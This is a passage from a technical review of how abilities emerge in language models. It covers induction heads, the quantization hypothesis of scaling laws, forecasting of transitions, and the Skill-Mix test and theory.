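1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it. At "Brandt" it stores the information that the preceding token was "Ada".
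2. In a later layer, the query at the second "Ada" matches any position that carries the mark "preceded by Ada". The induction head therefore attends to "Brandt".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there into the prediction, which makes "Brandt" more probable as the next token.

This takes at least two layers. An attention head scores a pair of positions using only the information stored at those two positions. In a one-layer model, the information stored at "Brandt" doesn't include the fact that "Ada" came before it.

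The rule works for any A and B, not just common word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) test for this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability.

### An abrupt change early in training

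Most papers measure in-context learning by accuracy on particular tasks, such as translation after a few solved examples. Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a more general measure, the difference between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

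Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the effect of learning three-digit addition would be far too small to see there.

After the change, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models still predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. By this measure, in-context learning emerges, in Wei and colleagues' sense, only between one layer and two. That threshold follows from how the mechanism works, unlike the minimum depth that Zhao and colleagues found for counting.

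The case that induction heads cause the improvement is much stronger for small models.

| Evidence | Models | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window | All sizes with at least two layers | Correlational |
| A change that makes induction easier to learn also brings the improvement forward | One and two layers | Causal |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Up to six layers | Causal |
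| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | 13 billion parameters | A few examples |

To make induction easier, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position *j* = s × (key at *j*) + (1 − s) × (key at *j* − 1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1. The mixed key at "Brandt" already contains a trace of "Ada", so a single layer is enough. One-layer models with this change learned to use their context, and two-layer models learned it earlier than usual. In the removal experiments, almost all in-context learning in small models built only from attention came from induction heads. In small models that also had ordinary neural layers, the heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that they do most of the work only suggestive.

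They ran no removal experiments on the full-scale models. They also saved those models only when the number of training steps doubled, so at most one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which makes it hard to judge how abrupt the change was. Other mechanisms that combine heads may form in the same window. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes one candidate, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. In Pythia and GPT-2 models, these are distinct from induction heads but correlated with them.

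Copying also cannot explain everything models do with examples. After "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru", the right continuation is "Lima", which the prompt does not contain. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained a small network on a problem of this kind, in which it had to infer from examples which of T tasks applied. Its accuracy rose in three stages. The network first ignored the examples and scored about 1/T, then attended to the labels alone and reached about 75 per cent, and finally combined each item with its label and reached 100 per cent. Each stage had its own attention patterns, so one in-context ability can involve several jumps in accuracy.

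For plain copying, the induction head alone can account for the drop in loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

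### Random timing in Pythia models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar changes in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten random seeds at each size and four simple tasks:

- finishing the second copy of a string of numbers;
- completing a word that the text has already used;
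- continuing a numbered list;
- picking the right name in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

An ability counted as present once the right token was the model's most probable next token. On the number string, all ten models succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. Models that differed only in their seeds acquired the ability at different times, but larger models acquired it earlier on average.

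Truong and Truong supposed that a sudden improvement during training could also appear as a sudden improvement across model sizes, and the pattern here is similar. Every Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps, and more of the small models than the large ones finish without the ability. Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed decided whether a network learned long addition. This result extends their work by showing that the seed also affects when an ability appears.

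The probability of the right token also jumped, so the threshold in the definition did not create the change. But for most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. That is nearly as long as the window in which the Anthropic models changed, and finer checkpoints might show a steep but continuous rise. Baherwani and colleagues also tested one prompt at a time, because the model began to answer different prompts for the same task correctly at different steps. A benchmark score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually.

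To find what had changed, they compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt, recorded an attention head's pattern in the later checkpoint, and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. After testing each head this way, they combined the 16 with the largest effect, which recovered most of the ability. In the number task, the useful patterns included attention to the previous token and attention to the token to be copied, the two parts of an induction head.

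The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the information once its heads attended to the right places. This is strong causal evidence for these tasks, but they are favourable cases because the answer is a token in the prompt, so attending to it supplies much of the solution. In three-digit addition, the answer is usually not in the prompt, and a model with correct attention would still have to calculate the sum. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and the abilities elementary.

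### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that each have one. In one task, the network reads a row of random bits and predicts a second row, where each bit is 1 if an odd number of a few particular bits in the first row are 1. If three bits matter, a network that attends to only two of them does no better than guessing, because the third reverses the answer half the time. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, as the network learned the attention pattern for one output bit after another.

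Patterns of medium density were hardest in this task, although the paper's title emphasizes sparse patterns, which involve only a few of the available tokens. This may be because a row of 16 bits has more possible patterns at medium density than at low or high density.

| Relevant bits out of 16 | Possible choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 560 |
| 8 | 12,870 |
| 16 | 1 |

The order matches the results, even though training does not try these choices one by one. Networks learned very sparse and very dense patterns, but struggled when about half the bits mattered. With 32 bits, they almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless it depended on a single bit or all of them.

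The other task separates length from the complexity of the pattern. The network reads successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each new value depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. The pattern stays equally simple as the row gets longer, but longer rows prolonged the flat stretch at the start of training. At 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. This is probably because attention starts out nearly uniform. Spread evenly over 512 positions, it gives the three relevant cells about 0.6 per cent in total. They therefore barely affect the prediction, which provides little signal for increasing the attention they receive.

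Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that attention was the obstacle by adding a bonus to the scores of the right cells, which shortened the flat stretch to about 100 steps at every length they tested. The difficulty also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes positions with a fixed learned table instead of attention, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automaton.

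More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so more heads mean more chances to find the pattern. If each head had a 1 per cent chance of finding it in a given period, the 70-million-parameter Pythia, with 48 heads, would succeed 38 per cent of the time, and the 410-million-parameter model, with 384 heads, 98 per cent.

The Pythia models could provide a good test of this idea, because the 1-billion-parameter model has only 128 heads, fewer than the 160-million-parameter model. If the number of heads matters most, the 1-billion-parameter model should acquire these abilities later than the 410-million-parameter model. Baherwani and colleagues did not test models larger than 410 million parameters. They also note that the positions to attend to are fixed in their artificial tasks, whereas an induction head must find a different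 position in every text.

### The part played by training data

Training favours induction heads only when the context helps the network predict. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied the data while keeping the network the same. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character's label stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise it. They then tested in-context learning with new characters and arbitrary labels, which a network could get right only by using the examples in the sequence.

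In-context learning appeared when there were many rare characters and they came in bursts, so that the character to be labelled had often occurred several times earlier in the same sequence. With bursts in 90 per cent of sequences, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. It also grew stronger when each character had several possible labels and kept the same one only within a sequence. All these changes make memorising labels harder or looking back at earlier examples more useful. Natural language has the same properties. For example, a rare surname tends to recur within one story, and a word can change its meaning between texts.

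The networks usually learned either to use the context or to memorise, and some used the context early in training but later relied more on memory. They kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, about as words are distributed in many languages. Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same data. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the effects of the data in a minimal network built only from attention.

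These experiments used images, so their thresholds do not carry over to text, but they show that a larger training set could produce in-context learning because of what it contains. If the results were plotted against scale, the number of tokens would appear to be the cause. Baherwani and colleagues found a related effect: briefly training language models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before ordinary text tended to make word repetition appear earlier, although they used only four seeds.

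### Sudden and gradual attention

*Phase Transitions in Attention* derives the abrupt change mathematically for the first half of the mechanism, the previous-token head. A network with one attention layer learns to output, at each position, the token before it. The theory treats its attention pattern as a mixture,

pattern = c₁ × (equal attention to every token) + c₂ × (attention to the previous token only),

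apart from constants that depend on the length of the sequence. It then calculates how probable each mixture is, given the training examples and the random distribution from which the weights start. The most probable mixture is the lowest point of a landscape over c₁ and c₂, and the landscape changes as the number of examples grows.

The result depends on how the head turns scores into weights. Standard transformers use softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. With softmax, the landscape has two valleys, one near equal attention and one near copying. At about 300 examples in the experiment, the copying valley became the deeper one, so the most probable pattern jumped to it and the loss dropped discontinuously. Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the freezing of water.

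Linear attention uses the scores directly, without the exponential. With it, the network first made no use of the context, then attended equally to all of it, and then the copying pattern sharpened gradually between about 300 and 800 examples. The exponential in softmax gives some intuition for the difference, because a preference for the right token has little effect until it is strong. If 99 tokens have a score of 0 and the right one has a score of 2, softmax gives the right token 7 per cent of the attention. At a score of 4 it gives 36 per cent, and at 6 it gives 80 per cent.

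Standard training showed the same contrast, so the result is not limited to the idealised calculation. The theory explains why the change is abrupt more directly than the other accounts of this mechanism, and it predicts that language models with linear attention should acquire copying less suddenly. However, its threshold is an amount of data, and the theory describes which pattern the data favour, not how long training takes to reach it. The task also gives the network the right answer at every position, whereas a language model has to learn from predicting text that copying is useful.

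### Forecasting the transition from its first half

If a previous-token head has to form before induction can, its appearance might be an early sign of induction. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on 30 two-layer transformers that were trained on an artificial language and differed only in their random seeds. It counted a warning when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10, and a transition when the loss on repeated sequences had improved by at least 2.

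The alarms went off in nearly the same order as the transitions (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training run. A rule using only the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the transition as it happened. The transitions occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm narrowed this to a 300-step interval. This improves on knowing the settings alone, though the seeds did not differ much to begin with.

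This is progress on a problem that Nanda and colleagues left open. They had to examine the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for, while Howe could use a mechanism already known from other models. Howe also fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. The interval was right for all ten networks with a wider design and less repetition, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

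As a harder test, Howe used networks that could never learn induction. There were no false alarms in ten networks trained without repeated sequences or in five with only one layer. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token was useful for another reason. With this language, the previous-token head formed even in networks that could not learn induction, and the alarm was false in all ten of them. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required some improvement in copying.

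The fixed lead of 975 steps did not survive a change in training settings either. Halving the learning rate stretched the gap by a factor of 2.3. Across 80 networks the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the transition, which gives the rule

time of transition ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

Howe found this rule after seeing the data, then confirmed it on five new networks. Nobody has explained the fraction.

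Howe limits the claim to small models and named abilities with a known precursor, and the forecasts cover only one ability. In public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another open family, the previous-token head also appears before induction, but the checkpoints are too sparse to test the timing for each seed. All the Pythia models Howe examined acquired induction at about 2 billion tokens. The wide spread that Baherwani and colleagues report must therefore come partly from the tasks, and they too found that simple repetition appears early. One Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability, so a correct forecast of when an ability will appear does not show that it will last.

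Nobody knows of a precursor for most abilities that worry safety researchers. The method also forecasts only when an ability will appear within one training run, not how large a model must be to have it.

### Whether in-context learning explains emergent abilities

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* Based on more than 1,000 experiments, they argue that supposed emergent abilities are not truly emergent, but result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. On this view, a model that translates a sentence after three examples combines what it remembers about two languages with a general skill of following examples, without having acquired a separate ability to translate on request.

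This changes the meaning of "emergent". Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability without regard to what it consists of, while Lu and colleagues require that simpler abilities cannot account for it. That requirement is reasonable when the question is whether models are acquiring unexpected new powers, but it doesn't remove the jump in the scores.

Their account does help explain which abilities appear. It replaces a long list of unrelated abilities with three ingredients. It can also be tested, because it would be wrong if a model given no examples or instructions did well on a task that requires more than recall and knowledge of language. Independent evidence suggests that in-context learning matters for test scores. The version of Llama 2 that lost this skill during further training did worse on exams in its new language.

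Induction heads are less helpful in explaining when abilities appear. GPT-3's models with 13 and 175 billion parameters both had worked examples in their prompts, but only the larger one could reliably add three-digit numbers. If the Anthropic results carry over to GPT-3, both models had acquired induction heads early in training and gained about as much from a longer context, so the smaller model did not fail because it couldn't copy from context. It may have lacked a more demanding kind of in-context learning, such as inferring a procedure from examples, or it may have remembered too little arithmetic. Either would explain the failure, but not why models overcome it somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

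## Sparse parity and the sum of many skills

Induction heads cause a visible bump in the loss curve when they form, but most new abilities do not visibly change the curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that the smooth part of the curve also consists of sudden improvements, so many and so small that only their sum is visible. They first tested the idea on an artificial task for which they had chosen every skill.

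### Many puzzles in one dataset

Multitask sparse parity is a collection of puzzles about strings of bits. Each string starts with a label that identifies the puzzle, and the answer depends on a few positions in the rest of the string, which are fixed for that puzzle. The answer is 1 if the sum of the bits at those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Here are three puzzles applied to the same eight bits, 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1.

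| Label | Positions that matter | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2, 3, 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1, 5, 8 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The network never sees the second column. It has to work out from examples which positions go with which label.

In their main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 500 puzzles, each depending on 3 of 100 bits. The most common puzzle appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth most common. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then fell quickly, at a different time for each puzzle, while the average loss fell smoothly. Each puzzle also had a rough minimum network size for learning it. The experiment therefore produced both many emergent abilities and a smooth scaling law. All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the sudden drops, because the experiment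 measured loss.

### Why progress on one puzzle is abrupt

Finding only two of the three positions does not help, as in the bit task that Baherwani and colleagues used. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100.

The layered structure of a network adds to the delay. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, describe the strength of a skill as R = v·w, where v and w are weights in two successive layers and S is the strength that gives the right answers. A change in v has little effect while w is small, and the reverse. If the two weights start out equal, gradient descent gives

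dR/dt = 2ηp · R · (S − R),

where η is the learning rate and p is the share of training examples that use the skill. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to R. A skill that starts at a millionth of its full strength spends about 73 per cent of its climb to 90 per cent just getting to 10 per cent. With a single weight in place of the product, progress would be fastest at the start.

The equation also gives the order of learning. A skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

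### From skills to a scaling law

The quantization hypothesis applies this picture to natural data such as text. It has three parts.

1. Predicting the data takes a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A network either has a given one or lacks it.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, and larger networks get further down the same list.
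3. The frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law.

Let p_k be the share of examples that use the *k*-th most common skill:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / Z,

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each example uses one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those examples from b to a. A network with the first n skills still has the extra loss b − a on every example that uses a later one, so

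L(n) = a + (b − a) × (sum of p_k for all k > n) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α).

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^(−(α+1)), which lowers the exponent by one.

With α = 0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 skills multiplies the reducible loss (the part above a) by 10^(−0.4), which leaves about 40 per cent of it. The first 100 skills cover about 87 per cent of all examples, and the next 900 cover only another 8 per cent.

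To turn this into a law about parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number τ of examples to learn each skill. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_n examples of the *n*-th skill, so the rarest skill the network can learn is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)). Ten times the data therefore adds fewer skills than ten times the parameters, because a rare skill takes up no more parameters than a common one but requires a bigger dataset to supply its τ examples.

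| Ten times more | Skills learned | Exponent of the loss | Reducible loss left if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 times as many | α | 40% |
| Data or training steps | 5.2 times as many | α/(α+1) | 52% |
| Compute, optimally divided | 2.6 times as many | α/(α+2) | 68% |

The last row comes from Nam and colleagues, who define compute as parameters times training steps. The best way to divide a given amount of compute between the two is to train a network just long enough to learn all the skills it has room for.

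The derivation also agrees with Gu and colleagues' work on memorised biographies. In both theories, the frequency of the rarest thing a model can learn falls as the model's size to the power −(α+1). Gu and colleagues derive the threshold for a single fact from the scaling law for loss, while Michaud and colleagues assume the thresholds and derive the scaling law from them.

On this account, performance on a benchmark should jump if it depends on one skill or on several with similar frequencies, and improve gradually if it depends on skills with widely different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. To do this, someone would have to isolate the skill and count its uses before any model has it.

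Other papers use the hypothesis as a premise. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that network designs that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to model training on a limited supply of text, and points out that the separate laws for parameters and data do not determine how the two limits combine. Michaud and colleagues treat the limits as independent bottlenecks, although they acknowledge that larger networks learn more from the same data and that developers can trade one resource for the other.

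### How well the formulas fit the puzzles

Even on their own task, Michaud and colleagues found clean power laws whose exponents differed somewhat from the theory's predictions. With α = 0.4, the loss should fall with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but they measured about 0.45. The time to learn a puzzle grew as p^(−0.81) rather than the predicted p^(−1), so rare puzzles took less extra time than expected. The exponent for data was also too high when α was small, probably because they stopped training before the networks had learned every puzzle they could. The number of puzzles the networks eventually learned did follow the formula.

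The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may be part of the reason. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which takes relatively larger steps for weights that rarely receive a signal. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) varied Adam's settings on the same task and found none that gave exactly the predicted exponents.

Nam and colleagues calibrated their equation on a network that learned a single puzzle, then used it to predict how networks would learn five. The calibration required one constant for each resource. The network took 22 times as long as the idealised model, and needed about 800 examples and 4 hidden neurons per skill. They trained the new networks on five puzzles with α = 0.6, which made the fifth puzzle 13 times rarer than the first. By their formula, a network should master the first puzzle with a dataset of about 1,350 examples and the fifth with about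 17,700. The predictions roughly matched the points at which the networks began to learn the later skills, whether they varied time, data or size. In a transformer, too, the time at which the kth skill emerged grew as k^(α+1).

This predicts later jumps from an earlier one, which few theories of emergence do. But real networks finish learning a skill more slowly than the formula allows, since several neurons contribute and some lag behind. As the amount of data grows, they change more abruptly than predicted. Results across network sizes varied a lot between runs, because a network occasionally uses its few neurons for a rare skill and misses a common one. The equation also contains each skill as a ready-made function and only adjusts its strength, so it doesn't explain how a network discovers the right three positions. The constant of 22 stands in for that process, and nobody has such a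 constant for a skill in language.

### Evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same structure in Pythia. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). The average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, except in the largest model. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters leaves 83 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters.

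On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token monogenic, since it would depend on one skill, and the second polygenic, since it would depend on several. This keeps the hypothesis consistent with the data but makes it harder to test, because a sum of enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. They concede that a theory of smooth improvement might be simpler. With only one run per size, some of the sharp drops could also be noise. The distribution of losses over tokens also lacks the two separate peaks that appear when a network has either solved a puzzle or not.

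They also tried to find the skills directly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how training would change every weight to predict that token better. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same weights to predict both. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well into 400 clusters. Many were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence, though most clusters contained only predictions of the same token.

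Under the theory, cluster sizes should fall with rank at an exponent of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, which is weak support for the theory. When they applied the method to the parity puzzles, where they knew the exponent was −1.4, they got about −1.1. Word frequencies in text also fall with rank at an exponent of roughly −1, so clusters that mostly collect one word each might show a similar slope whether or not skills are discrete.

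Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide much more data, from over 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each token in a fixed test set and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. The drops in loss had a similar shape whether they came early or late, and the number of tokens learned at each stage fell off roughly as a power law. When they replaced every token's drop with the average drop, centred on that token's learning time, the sum still reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell across training steps, dataset sizes and model sizes.

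Part of this agreement is automatic, because curves that fit the individual tokens must add up to the total. The substantive finding is that the timing of the drops matters and differences in their shape hardly do. But a good fit does not prove that anything discrete happened, because a token is not a skill and an S-curve can be shallow. Each fit also captures only the largest drop, so it may miss the several smaller ones that Michaud and colleagues saw.

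Wang and colleagues used the learning times to speed up training. They gave more weight to documents whose tokens a model was due to learn in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. They got a similar gain when they instead predicted each document's loss with a smooth power law, so the speed-up doesn't depend on sudden learning.

### Whether skills are independent

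The simplest version of the hypothesis treats skills as unrelated, which its proponents regard as a main weakness. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, modifies the puzzles so that two labels can be active at once. The answer then depends on six positions instead of three. A network starting from scratch would have to find the right 6 positions out of 100, which allow 1.2 billion combinations, but a network that has already solved the two smaller puzzles only has to combine their answers.

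Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build such dependence into the theory. The time to learn a skill becomes

time ∝ (difficulty, given the skills the network already has) / (share of examples that use the skill).

Their example is computing x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that has learned to square a number and can do so three times. If one skill appears in 5 per cent of examples and another in 1 per cent, but the common skill is ten times as difficult, the network should learn the rare one in half the time.

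Frequency predicted the order of learning fairly well when difficulty was the same. On 64 parity puzzles of equal complexity, the rank correlation between how common a puzzle was and how late the network learned it was −0.80. Chance has more influence when skills are equally common. In the bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, the rules for the output bits came up equally often, and networks with different random seeds learned them in different orders. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, show examples of tokens whose loss fell at nearly the same point in three separate runs. Large differences in frequency may set the broad order, and the seed may determine the order of skills with similar frequency.

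Dependence also changes the shape of the jumps. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues combined two parities with a rule under which the answer is 0 only if both are 1. A network that knows only how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits. If it learns one of the two parities, it can be certain of the answer half the time, and the loss falls to 0.5 bits. The loss on one highlighted task paused near that level, then dropped again once the network had learned the other parity. The all-or-nothing jumps in the original puzzles are thus partly a property of parity, where partial knowledge doesn't lower the loss. Partial knowledge may help more often with language abilities that need several skills.

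### Whether there is a natural unit of skill

The same puzzles can also break down into different skills depending on the training data, so a list of skills cannot be drawn up from the tasks alone. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of puzzles in which one (the child) uses the answer to the other (the parent). When child puzzles were 1.1 times as common as their parents, the networks learned the parents first. When child puzzles were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently by a shortcut that did not use the parent's answer.

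A method for finding skills in a trained network has a similar problem. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six", and decomposed its training into units that each switch on at some point. With one cut-off for how much a unit must explain, they found 13 units, and a finer analysis gave 22. A simplified model built from the 13 units agreed with the transformer on 84.7 per cent of predictions. The description is useful, but the units are hardly natural if their number depends on the cut-off, and the team has not yet checked whether different training runs give the same ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises a related objection to the original hypothesis, that researchers can identify quanta only afterwards and often cannot interpret them.

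The scaling law is harder to test if skills can differ in size. If the *k*-th skill takes up space in proportion to k^δ, the exponent for parameters changes from α to α/(1 + δ). An exponent of about 0.27 could then come equally from α = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, or from α = 0.27 with all skills the same size.

### Gradual refinement

A network might also improve by making one computation steadily more accurate. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) studies small transformers that predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, the simplex of the title. Transformers trained on this task are known to represent this point in their final layer.

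Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps and repeatedly measured how accurately a simple linear formula could recover the right point from that layer. After a brief initial period, the error fell steadily, roughly as a power law, and so did the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. The networks had a rough version of the right representation early on and kept improving it, rather than acquiring a list of separate skills.

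The evidence is preliminary. The transformers had only about 142,000 parameters, and Farrugia-Roberts varied how long they trained but not how large they were. He claims that the two improvements are correlated and leaves open whether one causes the other. In a single longer run, the error began to rise again at some point after 30 million steps and then levelled off. A defender of the quanta hypothesis could reply that the sharpening consists of many tiny skills, but then the hypothesis would rule out almost nothing.

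Older derivations also obtain power laws without discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues describe one by Sharma and Kaplan, in which a network approximates a smooth function over data that varies in d dimensions. Dividing such a space into N cells makes each cell about N^(−1/d) wide. Errors shrink with the width of the cells, so the loss falls as a power of N, and more slowly when d is large. Wang and colleagues cite two recent studies that trace scaling laws to the structure of the data. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) study data generated by hierarchical grammars, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) use random graphs.

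A power law in the loss therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of theory is right, but the relation between exponents might be. If the exponent for parameters is α, the quantization hypothesis predicts an exponent of α/(α+1) for data, while some other theories predict α for both. For Pythia, the two predictions for data are 0.077 and 0.083, which are too close to distinguish with existing measurements. Pythia's exponents for training steps were between 0.037 and 0.06, lower than either prediction.

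Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size with different seeds to see whether the average loss on an apparently monogenic token falls smoothly. The average would not be enough, because the long-addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues show that average performance can rise gradually even when each network either has the ability or lacks it. The distribution of losses would be a better test. A discrete skill should split models of one size into two groups, whereas gradual refinement should produce a single group whose loss shifts as the models grow.

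## Writing that combines several skills

The quantization hypothesis treats skills as separate items that a network learns one by one. Ordinary writing uses several skills at once, and someone who can explain both a metaphor and a syllogism may still struggle to use both in two sentences about beekeeping. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of exercise into a test for language models.

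The test uses a list of 101 skills, each with an entry or listing on Wikipedia, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as duelling and gardening. Each prompt combines k random skills with one random topic, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that illustrates all the skills. In a simplified example with k = 3, the model has to write at most two sentences about sewing that contain modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), a red herring and a metaphor. The full prompt adds a definition and an example of each skill, and the model may revise its first answer.

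An answer earns one point for each of the k required skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to k − 1 sentences. The length limit means a model can't write a separate sentence for each skill. In the sewing example, the model compared stitches to notes in a symphony and then changed the subject to birdsong. The grader gave it 4.5 points out of 6, with one point each for the metaphor, the red herring, making sense and length, half a point for the topic and nothing for modus ponens.

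### Scores by model

Yu and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of 100 combinations and counted only the best attempt at each. The table shows how often the models got full marks when GPT-4 did the grading. The researchers stopped raising k for a model once its score fell below 5 per cent.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
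| Llama 2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

These models date from 2023 and are long outdated, so how the scores vary with model size matters more than how high they are. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger Llama 2 models can handle larger values of k and score better at any fixed k. The table supports this for pairs (k = 2). At k = 3, however, the 13-billion-parameter model succeeded on five combinations and the 70-billion-parameter model on two, a difference that could easily be chance.

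The choice of grader makes a bigger difference than that. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model graded its own answers, it scored 47 per cent at k = 3 instead of 2 per cent. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 more reliable, but the value of k at which a model seems to fail depends on the grader. Human graders would not easily settle the matter, because five researchers who graded a few answers differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

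### From lower loss to larger combinations

The test grew out of Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). The paper assumes the scaling law for loss and addresses what a lower loss implies about skills, without describing how training works.

1. Every piece of text requires m skills, drawn at random from a long list. Lines from each text to its skills form a graph.
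2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text. One example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A person knows at once who "they" are. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on this question.
3. Part of a model's loss on ordinary text is unavoidable, because writers can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest is excess loss. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on the questions closely follows the excess loss.
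4. If the average loss on the questions is δ, the loss can reach one half on at most a share 2δ of the texts. Call this share of misunderstood texts θ.
5. Nobody knows which texts these are. But each one is linked to m random skills, so the errors cannot pile up on most of the skills at once.

The fifth step is a theorem about random graphs. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have errors on no more than a share βθ of their texts, provided that

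m × θ × KL(αβ, α) > H(θ).

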